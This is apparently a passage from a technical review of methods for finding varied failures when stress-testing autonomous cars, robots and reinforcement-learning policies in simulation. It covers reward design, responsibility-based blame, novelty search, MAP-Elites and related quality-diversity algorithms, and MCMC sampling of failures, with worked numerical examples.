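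A stress test's results are sensitive even to the weights already in its reward. Before the main test of their commercial truck, Warner and colleagues varied the penalty α for runs without a collision and trained an adversary for 300 runs with each value. The failure rate was 45% with α at 500, 72% at 1,000, 55% at 5,000 and 96% at 10,000. The failures at the highest setting were also far less probable than those at the two lowest. Warner and colleagues mention dissimilarity terms as a possible addition to their reward, but their test didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether such a term would have helped the adversary find more than the truck's single collision pattern.

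The bonus also makes the reward change during the search. A path that gets a large bonus the first time gets a much smaller one once the list contains several similar failures. Tree search scores a branch by the average reward of all the runs that have passed through it, including early runs whose rewards are out of date, so it may keep returning to a branch with no new failures left. The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the same situation always gives the same reward, which would be true here only if the situation included the list of earlier failures.

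Tree search's own exploration bonus cannot replace a reward for new failures. The bonus favours rarely tried moves, but many different moves can lead to the same failure.

The bonus also makes the final ranking harder to interpret. Under the standard reward, the first failure on the list is roughly the most probable one found. With the bonus, a failure can rank high because it is probable, because it is unusual, or because the search found it when the list was short. An engineer who wants to know which failures are likely has to calculate their probabilities separately, which is easy because the test stores the disturbances.

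Averaging can favour copies here, as it does in a diversity score. Suppose the list contains three failures with straight, parallel paths, two in the same place and one 10 metres to the side. An exact copy of the third path would earn more than a new path halfway between the two positions, because the copy's average distance from the list is 6.7 metres and the new path's is only 5 metres. A bonus based on the distance to the nearest earlier failure would give 0 to the copy and 5 metres to the new path.

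Restarting the search avoids the need to change the reward. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) describes a method that repeats its optimisation from very different starting points in unexplored parts of the search space. The method found 13 critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo software, compared with 5 for adaptive stress testing and 1 for random changes to scenarios. However, every search may end in the same failure unless the starting points differ in ways that affect the controller's behaviour.

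### Counting only collisions the car should have avoided

Corso and colleagues' second change was meant to exclude irrelevant collisions. If a pedestrian runs into a stopped car, for example, the collision is valid, but no change to the car's controller would prevent it. To filter out such cases, the team used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

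RSS first defines a safe distance. For a car travelling at v₁ behind another road user travelling in the same direction at v₂, and with no reaction time, it is

d = v₁²/(2·b_min) − v₂²/(2·b_max)

b_min is how hard the following car must be prepared to brake, and b_max is how hard the car in front might brake. The formula compares their stopping distances. Corso and colleagues set both values to 0.7 times gravity, or 6.9 metres per second squared. A car at 11.1 metres per second then needs 9.0 metres to stop for a pedestrian standing in the road. A car at 12.5 metres per second needs to stay only 2.4 metres behind a car at 11.1 metres per second, because the car in front also needs room to stop.

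A similar formula applies to the sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when the distances ahead and to the side are both too short, and the one that became too short last determines what the car must do. If a pedestrian is already in the car's path and the car gets too close, the car must brake. If the car is passing a pedestrian who then walks into its side, it only has to avoid moving sideways towards them. A car that does what the rules require at a given time step has behaved properly, even if a collision follows.

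The blame-based reward uses the share of time steps in which the car behaved improperly. A collision counts as a failure only if this share is above a threshold. The share also replaces the distance to the pedestrian in the penalty for runs without a failure. Corso and colleagues expect runs with more improper behaviour to be more likely to end in a collision, so they want the search to move towards them. But the printed formula subtracts β times the share, which would steer the search away from improper behaviour if β is positive. The minus sign is therefore probably a misprint.

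The team tested this reward separately, with one car and one pedestrian. They used reinforcement learning to train one adversary with the standard reward and another with the blame-based reward, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the standard reward, the car was at fault in only a small number of collisions, and it was not at fault in the most common type. With the blame-based reward, every collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

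In an example run with the standard reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was slowing down as it passed. In a run with the blame-based reward, the collision happened when the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

This is good evidence that a search can find blameworthy collisions when it is rewarded for finding them. It is weaker evidence that the reward reveals more faults, because the team judged the results by the same measure the search had optimised, the share of improper behaviour. They did not count different types of failure in this experiment, so all the blameworthy collisions could be of one kind.

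Blame under RSS also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. In the second example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping. RSS blame depends only on how the car moved, so a car with a bad planner gets the same blame as a car with a good planner that received false readings. The rules also apply to a response only once the situation has become dangerous, so a car can approach a crosswalk too fast without any improper behaviour until the last moment.

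The threshold can treat identical mistakes differently depending on the length of the run. If a car brakes too weakly for ten time steps, that is 25% of a 40-step run but 10% of a 100-step run, so a threshold of 20% would count the collision in the shorter run and discard the one in the longer run. The assumed reaction time also matters. Corso and colleagues set it to zero because their simulated car had no delay. Humeniuk and colleagues later chose 0.2 seconds for their highway tests, based on reports about automated driving systems. Using that value in the full RSS formula raises the safe distance in the pedestrian example from 9.0 to 11.5 metres, so some previously proper behaviour becomes improper.

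Blame has become more central to test design since then. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a high collision rate is necessary, but that a test's validity depends mainly on whether the tested system is responsible. Its framework considers responsibility when choosing which road user becomes the adversary, generating that adversary's path, and judging the collision. This should waste fewer runs than assessing responsibility only at the end. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) assigns separate reward values to collisions that the tested car caused, other collisions, and near misses. These graded rewards let the search learn even before it finds a collision for which the tested car is to blame.

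### Learning from people what looks dangerous

The standard reward needs a probability for every disturbance, but sometimes no sensible probability model exists. On a busy highway, for example, each driver's actions, such as braking or changing lanes, depend on what the others do. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023, presented at a robotics conference in 2021), Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probability with a learned estimate of how dangerous each moment would look to a person.

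Their method has three steps:

1. They collect runs from random simulation and from an ordinary stress test, and people label each state in them as dangerous or not.
2. They train a Bayesian neural network on these labels. For each new state, they run the network several times, which gives an average danger score μ and a variance σ² that reflects how uncertain the network is.
3. They use the score in the reward for each step, which is (1 − σ²)·β·μ + σ²·h. Here h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and β puts the two parts on a similar scale.

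The reward depends mostly on the human labels when the network is confident and mostly on the distance measure when it is uncertain. A run that never reaches a failure receives a reward of minus infinity. The expert knowledge therefore influences the whole run, and the search doesn't have to start in a state an expert picked.

The tested controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive fast without crashing, whereas the crosswalk tests used the Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula for keeping a safe distance. The simulation put 40 vehicles on a three-lane highway, and the adversary controlled the eight closest to the tested car. Each of the eight had five possible actions, so the adversary chose among 390,625 combinations at every step.

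Du and Driggs-Campbell compared their reward with two others. One used only the distance measure. The other rewarded moments when the controller's rating of its best action was much higher than its average rating across all actions. It fails in two common situations. A car with neighbours on both sides and a safe gap ahead has only one good action, so the reward is high although nothing is wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, every action is equally bad, so the ratings hardly differ and the reward is low just when the danger is greatest. In the experiment, this second reward produced only slightly more unsafe behaviour than the distance measure.

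The reward based on human labels did better than the distance measure. In one of two starting configurations, it raised the median share of time steps with RSS violations from 21% to 32%. Results in the other configuration shifted in the same direction. This comparison is more convincing than the earlier blame experiment because the network was trained without RSS, whereas the blame experiment used the same rules for both the reward and the evaluation.

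The failures were more dangerous, but the evidence that they were more varied is thin. Du and Driggs-Campbell describe them as more diverse because the share of dangerous states varied more from run to run, but two runs with very different shares could still involve the same mistake. In the example runs they describe, the human-based reward led to unsafe following and to lane changes that cut off other cars, both of which the simpler rewards had already produced. The reward also has no term for probability, so the search no longer favours likely failures.

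### Stress-test rewards since 2025

Engineers can write several fixed rewards for different types of failure, instead of one reward that changes as failures accumulate. *AED* (2025) uses language models to write three such rewards, for collisions on the left, on the right and at the rear, and trains a separate adversary with each. It tests this on a highway and a roundabout, with three driving policies and two or three adversarial vehicles. Over three rounds of training, the method found all three types of collision or came close in every setting. The comparison method used the same handwritten reward each time.

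Fixed rewards avoid tuning γ and the outdated averages in the search tree, but a person or a language model has to name the failure types first. The rewards targeted three types, and the highest possible score was also three, so the test measures how well the adversaries follow instructions, not whether they would find an unexpected type.

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) stays closer to the 2019 approach. Its collision reward includes a diversity bonus, and it adds penalties for harsh manoeuvres and unnatural driving. In simulated traffic on streets from four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong, the search caused a collision in 85% of 2,000 runs and found an average of 428 "novel" collisions per run. Without the penalties, the figures were 75.6% and 381.

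This comparison changes the penalties, not the diversity bonus, so it doesn't measure what the bonus contributes. Li and colleagues also don't define when a collision is novel. The vehicle controlled by the search mostly braked hard with the penalties, but used a much wider range of manoeuvres without them. If the manoeuvres became more alike while the count of novel collisions rose, that count probably reflects small differences between paths more than different kinds of failure.

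*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that choose driving actions from a written description of the traffic. An adversary changes the description, for example by removing a sensor reading, adding noise or reordering the details. The highway test allows 240 combinations of such changes. For each combination the adversary tries, the method samples several decisions from the model and scores how undesirable they are. The adversary's reward is the increase in this score since its last change, so the rewards over a sequence of changes add up to the score of the final description.

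Two of the three scores that Chakraborty and colleagues tried measure how much the model's decisions disagree with one another. They call one of these "action diversity", but it does not reward finding different failures, so a search could maximise it by returning to the same confusing description repeatedly. However, the method stores every combination it visits, so an engineer can use the finished tree to see which other changes also made the model unreliable.

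Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system with several adversarial ships at once. The adversary can't observe the internal state of some parts of the simulation, so it uses a neural network with a memory of past observations. The reward guides the adversarial ships towards interception and discourages abrupt turns. After training on many traffic situations, the adversary remained effective in different encounters and against another version of the collision avoidance system. Varying the starting situations is another way to find varied failures, though one adversary may still use the same tactic in all of them.

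*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) directly measures repetition in newer collision searches. It gives each collision a "fingerprint" and divides the number of distinct fingerprints by the number of scenarios executed. Over ten runs, its own method, in which one language model guides another, averaged 0.90, while ChatScene averaged 0.64 and PAFOT 0.52. ChatScene's proposals differed a good deal from one another, but many of them produced similar behaviour in the simulator. A bonus for unusual proposals would therefore have rewarded ChatScene for variety that its collisions didn't have.

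## What do novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms find?

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms look for variety in what happens in the simulator rather than in how the scenarios were set up. They give each run a behaviour descriptor and keep runs with different descriptors in an archive. Both come from evolutionary computation, in which an algorithm keeps a set of candidates and repeatedly copies some of them with random changes, called mutations.

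### Novelty search

Researchers first used novelty search to design controllers. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can cause a search to get stuck. For example, a search for a walking robot might reward the distance covered before a fall. The best early robots are those that fall forward the furthest, and small changes to them may never produce a walk. Novelty search instead rewards falling in a new way. Once the archive of past behaviours contains a few ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

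Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Run every candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Score each candidate by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, counting both the archive and the current candidates.
3. Add a candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Mutate the highest-scoring candidates to produce the next set.

The score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

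where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours and dist is the distance between descriptors.

Suppose the descriptor is a car's speed when it comes closest to a pedestrian, k is 3, and the archive holds runs at 4, 5, 6 and 13 metres per second. A new run at 5.5 scores 0.83, and one at 10 scores 4.0. With a threshold of 2, only the run at 10 joins the archive.

An exact copy of the run at 13 would score 5.0, more than the run at 10, because two of its three nearest neighbours are far away. The dissimilarity bonus of Corso and colleagues has the same weakness, but in novelty search the problem is temporary, because another copy scores zero once the archive holds three runs at 13.

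Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on robots in simulated mazes, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. They compared it with a search that rewarded finishing close to the goal and with one that selected robots at random. In a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search solved the task in 39 of 40 attempts, the goal-directed search in 3 and random selection in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

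A stress test can reach a similar dead end. For example, a pedestrian may pass just behind a car in a run that no small change would turn into a collision. A search that rewards small miss distances will favour this run over one with a larger gap that is only a few changes away from a failure. Novelty search doesn't reward small miss distances, but it doesn't reward failures either, so it can use most of its runs to find new ways of driving safely.

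### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms add a preference for good candidates, but only among those that behave alike. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The engineer chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptors, then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which creates a grid. The best candidate found so far in each cell is called its *elite*. The algorithm works as follows:

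1. Generate some random candidates, evaluate them, and keep the best one in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy to obtain its descriptor and quality.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. Store the copy if the cell is empty or its elite has lower quality, and otherwise discard the copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

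A small driving test shows how this works. The descriptors are the car's speed when it comes closest to a pedestrian and how hard it brakes. A smaller gap between the car and the pedestrian counts as higher quality, because the test is looking for collisions. After the first random runs, the archive contains these gaps in metres:

| Hardest braking | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
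| 6–9 m/s² | 2.4 | 1.6 | empty |
| 3–6 m/s² | empty | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 0–3 m/s² | 3.0 | empty | empty |

The algorithm picks the run with the 0.6-metre gap and makes the pedestrian step out 0.3 seconds later. In the new run, the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and passes the pedestrian at 8 metres per second, with a gap of 1.1 metres. The new run belongs in the top middle cell, where it replaces the elite, which had a gap of 1.6 metres. The original run stays in the cell below.

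A search that only minimised the gap would have discarded the new run, because it is further from a collision than its parent. MAP-Elites keeps it, and a later mutation may turn it into a run where the car collides despite braking hard. If the car had passed at 12 metres per second, the run would have entered the top right cell regardless of its gap, because that cell was empty.

Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty because no candidate can belong there or because the search failed to find one. An engineer therefore can't treat an empty cell as evidence of safety.

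### Changing the scenario instead of the controller

Engineers designing a controller use these algorithms to search for controllers that perform a fixed task, whereas those testing a controller keep it fixed and search for scenarios. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) applies this testing approach to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, also called policies. An initial position can be described by how it makes the policy behave, so descriptors devised for comparing policies can also describe scenarios.

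The quality measure has to change too, because a success-or-failure result doesn't show whether a safe run was close to failing. Mazouni and colleagues use the total reward the policy earns during the run, which the search tries to minimize. The algorithm also records whether each run failed, so the engineer can filter the archive to keep only the failures when the search ends.

However, a run with low reward is not always a failure. A robot that stumbles for a long time without falling may earn less than one that falls near the finish. If both runs belong in the same cell, the archive keeps only the stumbling run, and filtering the final archive can't recover the fall. Engineers can avoid losing failures this way by saving every failed run separately.

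### A robot that stops at the wrong bottle

Testing robots with quality-diversity search goes back to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020). The paper tests a robot arm under shared control. A user steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick, and the robot guesses which bottle the user wants and helps to reach it.

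Each scenario with two bottles on the table consisted of nine numbers: two coordinates for each bottle and five sideways errors in the user's path. Quality was the time the arm took to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. One descriptor was the distance between the bottles, and the other was either the total error in the user's path or an estimate of how rationally the user was steering. The team also ran a version with three bottles.

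Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. Each method generated 10,000 scenarios in each of five trials. The table shows the average share of cells filled, including cells where the robot succeeded.

| Descriptors | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
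|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and path error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and path error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

MAP-Elites has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to fill these cells. But random sampling also has a real weakness, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis call *behaviour space distortion*. The total path error is small only if all five errors are small. When each error is drawn uniformly from its range, fewer than one scenario in 10,000 falls in the lowest tenth of the range for total error. Random testing will therefore almost never simulate a user who steers nearly perfectly, although many real users may steer that well.

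That part of the archive contained the most surprising failure. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the user steered almost perfectly towards the far one, the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there even as the user kept steering.

The team replayed the run and inspected the program to find the cause. The program assigned a constant cost to objects far from the arm and a smaller cost to nearby objects, which fell as the arm got closer. As the arm passed the near bottle, that bottle's cost dropped sharply, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the user wanted it. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently when the arm was close to the next point on the planned path, so the robot's motion cancelled the user's input.

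Removing the falling part of the cost made the arm reach the right bottle, both in this scenario and in one where a noisy user had misdirected it, which is strong evidence that this part of the cost caused the failures. The simulated user probably makes the failure look worse than it would be in practice, because a user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as hard as possible. Even so, Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm with joystick input.

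Neither descriptor measured whether the bottles were in line. The team found the failure through the archive, but they had to watch the run to see what was special about it. They suggest adding alignment as a descriptor and testing again, so an engineer can improve the descriptors as new failures turn up.

The team also used archives to compare this program with *policy blending*, which takes a weighted average of the user's and the robot's commands. An obstacle stood in front of the only bottle, and one MAP-Elites search generated 20,000 scenarios to test the two programs. Policy blending caused many collisions, some with a nearly perfect user. If the user steered left around the obstacle and the robot steered right, the average of two safe commands could lead straight into it, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. The original program caused very few collisions, which the team attributed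 to delays in the simulator.

### Counting faults in three standard tasks

Fontaine and Nikolaidis explained individual failures in depth, while Mazouni and colleagues measured how many failures the algorithms find. They tested one policy on each of three standard reinforcement learning tasks:

| Task | What the search changes | What counts as a fault | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The force on the spacecraft at the start | A crash, or flying out of view | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
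| Bipedal Walker | The types of 15 obstacles | The robot's body touches the ground | Average distance to the goal and average body angle |
| Taxi | The positions of the taxi, passenger and destination | Hitting a wall, or an illegal action | Number of actions before pick-up and number before drop-off |

They compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an earlier method that mutates starting situations and keeps those that lead to unusual sequences of states. Each method had 5,000 tests per task. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds and reported medians. The table below shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing. The figures for Lunar Lander and for MAP-Elites on Taxi are the largest gains reported.

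| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search did best on Bipedal Walker but worse than random testing on Taxi. Its results on Lunar Lander varied widely between seeds, which Mazouni and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the first set of candidates. They recommend algorithms that balance quality and novelty.

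The team measured variety by counting the cells in a 50-by-50 grid that contained at least one fault. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search filled 138% more. The other two tasks showed no significant difference, so the extra faults on Bipedal Walker mostly repeated behaviour that random testing had also found.

Even on Lunar Lander, the number of faults and the number of cells with faults both roughly tripled, so MAP-Elites may have found more kinds of faulty behaviour mainly because it found more faults. Lunar Lander was also easy to search, because each scenario was only two numbers. A plain 70 by 70 grid of starting forces would have fit the same budget, but the comparison didn't include one.

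A second measure of variety gave a different result. For each failed run, Mazouni and colleagues measured the average distance from the simulation's final state to the three nearest final states of other failures. On Lunar Lander, these distances were up to 30% smaller for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing. They suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often slid into the same edge of the landscape.

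This explanation is plausible, but the measure would have fallen anyway. If three times as many points are scattered over the same flat area, each is about 42% closer to its nearest neighbours. A 30% drop therefore doesn't show that the failures covered a smaller area. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest faults, and their final states were up to 50% more spread out than those from random testing, which may also be partly because there were fewer of them.

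The team then repeated the Bipedal Walker test with three other pairs of descriptors. MAP-Elites always found more faults than random testing, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search's results ranged from about 20% fewer faults than random testing to 90% more, because its score depends entirely on the descriptors. None of the pairs led to a significant gain in the number of cells with faults.

These experiments show that MAP-Elites can find more faults without more testing, but the evidence that it finds more varied faults comes from only one of the three tasks. All the tests used a fixed random seed, so a scenario always produced the same run. A policy might fail in other ways from the same starting positions with a different seed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses quality-diversity search, but to select tests that are difficult for many policies.

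### When every failure has the same score

In the bottle test, every run that reached the time limit had the same quality, 10 seconds. Such ties are a problem for algorithms that use improvements in quality to choose a search direction, as Nikolaidis (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of his group's work on generating test scenarios.

The review describes CMA-ME, which replaces the random mutations of MAP-Elites with CMA-ES. CMA-ME ranks each new scenario by how much it improves the archive, measured as the scenario's quality minus that of the elite it would replace. The search then moves towards the scenarios with the largest improvements. If the search is in a region where every cell already contains a timeout, another timeout doesn't improve the archive, so the search has no direction to follow.

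A later version, CMA-MAE, compares each new scenario with a threshold t instead of the elite's quality. Each cell has its own threshold, which rises gradually:

t ← (1 − α)·t + α·f

Here f is the quality of the new scenario and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a cell's threshold starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the search finds five timeouts there in a row, each with a quality of 10. Their improvements are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. A timeout in an unvisited cell is still an improvement of 10. The search therefore moves towards cells it has visited less often, even though every failure has the same quality.

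Nikolaidis reports that his group used this approach to test a robot that shares a workspace with a person. One possible descriptor was the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong goal for the person. It separates failures in which the robot misjudged the person's goal from those in which it guessed correctly and failed for another reason. In one scenario, the simulated person moved too fast for the robot to guess the goal. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but the arrangement of objects caused its arm to reach its joint limits.

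This descriptor is closer to a cause of failure than the distance between two bottles is. But using it requires access to the robot's internal estimates, and the engineer must already suspect that errors in those estimates matter.

### Failures that happen every time

Many simulators are not deterministic, so a scenario may fall in one cell on the first run and another on the second. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) address this problem in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*. They use CMA-MAE to generate rough terrains, each described by 64 numbers, for Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot with a fixed controller.

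The six descriptors describe what went wrong rather than the ground. The simulator gives the robot penalties for five kinds of error: turning wrongly, moving forwards at the wrong speed, moving sideways at the wrong speed, stumbling, and hitting the ground too hard. Each penalty's share of the total is one descriptor, and the sixth records whether the robot's pelvis ever hit the ground.

The team ran the robot on each terrain 20 times with slightly different starting states. For each penalty, they took the average over these runs and subtracted the standard deviation, then added up the results to get the terrain's quality. They also subtracted a term when only some of the runs ended in a pelvis collision. The search therefore favoured terrains on which the robot failed in a similar way each time. The penalties varied much less between runs than in a search that did not subtract the standard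 deviation.

Repeatable failures are easier to debug, but this measure of quality can give rare ones low scores. Suppose a terrain causes a penalty of 20 in one run out of 20 and no penalty in the other 19. Its average penalty is 1 and its standard deviation is about 4.4, so it scores 1 − 4.4 = −3.4, below a harmless terrain's score of 0. A fault that occurs in 5% of attempts may still be unacceptable in a real robot.

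The search produced 930 terrains, and Cassie's pelvis hit the ground at least once on 598 of them. The team was surprised to find that the robot consistently veered to one side when it crossed a narrow platform of a particular width. Tests on hand-built stairs and slopes might well have missed this failure, because it occurred only at that width.

### Removing the grid

The archive for Cassie had 200,000 cells, but only about 3,500 could be filled, because a terrain's five penalty shares must add up to one. The 930 terrains filled roughly a quarter of those.

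The number of cells in a grid also grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. An engineer can fix the number of cells and spread them over the space, but Nikolaidis points out that each cell then becomes so large that most new scenarios may land in the same one. A grid also needs limits for every descriptor, which are hard to choose when the descriptors are learned. Some failure searches already use learned descriptors. For example, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) builds its grid from a robot policy's internal representations.

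*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cells with a score. For each candidate, the algorithm finds all candidates of higher quality and measures the average distance to the k nearest of them. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores, up to a fixed number. The candidate with the highest quality gets an infinite score, so it always survives.

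Suppose three runs have qualities of 10, 8 and 3, their descriptors are speeds of 5, 5.5 and 14 metres per second, and k is 1. The first run is kept because no other run is better. The second is 0.5 metres per second from the nearest better run, and the third is 8.5 metres per second from the nearest better run. If the archive has room for two, it keeps the first and the third, even though the second has higher quality than the third, because the second run's speed is so close to the first's.

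Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested how well the method found varied controllers for simulated walking and maze tasks. It beat MAP-Elites on two of three walking tasks and matched it on the third, where MAP-Elites' grid suited the behaviours the controllers could reach. It also beat MAP-Elites in the mazes with every number of descriptors they tried.

These results may not carry over to failure search. If all failures have the same quality, none has a better neighbour, so they all get an infinite score and the algorithm does not favour failures that differ from each other. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari et al., 2026) uses a version that also counts neighbours of equal quality, which should solve this problem, but tests it only on standard benchmarks.

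Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the cells in another way. They treat each candidate as a lamp whose brightness is its quality and whose light fades with distance in descriptor space. The value at any point b is the strongest light that reaches it:

v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here fₙ and bₙ are the quality and descriptor of candidate n, and σ sets how far each candidate's influence extends in the descriptor space. The collection's score is the total of v over that space.

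This reduces the problem of near-copies on either side of a cell border. In the earlier example, crashes at 2.9 and 3.1 metres per second filled two cells, as did crashes at 1 and 10. If the crashes have equal quality and σ is 1 metre per second, adding the crash at 3.1 to the one at 2.9 raises the soft score by only 8%, while adding the crash at 10 to the one at 1 doubles it. The engineer still has to choose σ, just as they would have to choose the cell size for a grid.

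The algorithm that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis built on this score needs gradients, which describe how a small change in a candidate would affect its quality and descriptor. Simulators for testing controllers usually can't provide them. In robot tests, Nikolaidis's group worked around this by training a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario and using the network's gradients. They then ran selected scenarios in the simulator, because a failure the network predicts may not happen there.

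## Can failures be sampled in proportion to their probability?

An archive gives one cell to a failure behind half of all crashes and one cell to a failure behind one crash in a thousand. An engineer deciding what to repair first needs to know which is which. One way to find out is to draw samples from the *failure distribution*, the probability distribution of disturbance trajectories given that the system fails:

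p(x | failure) = p(x)/μ if x is in E, and 0 otherwise

Here μ is the total probability of failure. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of all failing trajectories add up to one.

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) points out that adaptive stress testing looks for the peak of this distribution. Samples from it also show where the rest of the probability lies. In the two-region example, about 66 of every 100 samples would have x₁ above 3, and most of the others would have x₂ below −3.2. A description's coverage is also easy to estimate as the share of samples that match it.

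The simplest sampler runs random simulations and discards the safe ones. This samples failures exactly in proportion to their probability, but it takes a lot of computation. To collect about 1,000 failures of their lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion simulations, which would take a single processor core 520 days. Faster samplers are designed to reproduce such a collection with far fewer simulations.

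### Walking from one failure to the next

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one failure and changes it a little at a time. Lipkis and Agogino use a simple version, the Metropolis algorithm:

1. Add a small random change to the current trajectory x to get a candidate x′.
2. Simulate the candidate. If the system doesn't fail, stay at x.
3. If it does fail, move to x′ with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always if x′ is the more probable of the two.
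4. Record the current trajectory, even if it hasn't changed, and repeat.

A chain that runs for long enough spends time in each part of E in proportion to that part's probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it works even when μ is unknown.

However, "long enough" can be impractically long. In their 2023 work on validation as inference, Delecki and colleagues give an example with a single disturbance s that follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails if s is above 5 or below −5, and these two failure modes are equally probable. But a chain at 5.2 can reach the other mode only in one jump of more than ten standard deviations, because the algorithm rejects every candidate in between. In practice, the chain will stay in the mode where it started, and its samples won't reveal that the other mode is missing.

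Delecki and colleagues smooth the boundary between safe and failing runs by multiplying a safe run's density by exp(−Δ²/2ε) rather than setting it to zero. Here Δ is the run's distance from failure and ε controls the amount of smoothing. When ε is small, a chain has trouble crossing between modes. With ε at 0.1, the density at s = 0 is about e¹¹⁴ times lower than at the peak. With ε at 1, the factor is about 500, so a chain can cross, but the peak has moved to s = 2.5, well inside the safe range. They found that values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

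Smoothing also gives the density a gradient, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses to take long steps instead of small random ones. This requires a simulator that supplies gradients. Each chain may still remain in one mode, so the experiments used 10 to 30 chains with different starting points. The table shows the share of samples that were failures.

| System | Random simulation | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
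|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural network controller | 0.3% | 98% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 0.05% | 78% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 0.003% | 16% |

In the pedestrian test, the comparison methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise. The Hamiltonian chains also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course.

Running several chains helps to find the failure modes, but it doesn't show their relative probabilities. Every chain contributes the same number of samples, so if no chain crosses between modes, each mode's share depends on how many chains started there. The pendulum results suggest that this happened. Falls had an average log-probability of −17.4 in one direction and −28.1 in the other. The average over all the chains' failures was −24.7, which implies that about two thirds of them were in the less probable direction. Random simulation produced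 only about 30 failures, but in the right proportions, and their average of −18.4 would fit about one tenth being in that direction.

Lipkis and Agogino start the chain from a failure found by adaptive stress testing, so it doesn't waste steps reaching a probable region. They tested this on a drone that fails if random disturbances push it down 15 metres in five steps. The exact probability of failure is 9.9 × 10⁻¹². They ran chains on a series of smoothed distributions and estimated 8.6 × 10⁻¹² from about ten million simulations. Random simulation would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure. Over 1,000 repetitions, their estimates of the log-probability were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average.

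That drone has only one way to fail. A second test used a hovering drone whose controller had a sign error, so it failed to correct the drone along four diagonal corridors. By symmetry, each corridor should account for a quarter of the failures. Lipkis and Agogino report that after ten million trials the samples still showed asymmetries from the stress test, though these were fading.

### A ladder from ordinary runs to failures

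Another way to avoid getting stuck is to begin with ordinary runs, before the modes separate. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a ladder of intermediate distributions:

pₖ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−βₖ · d(x))

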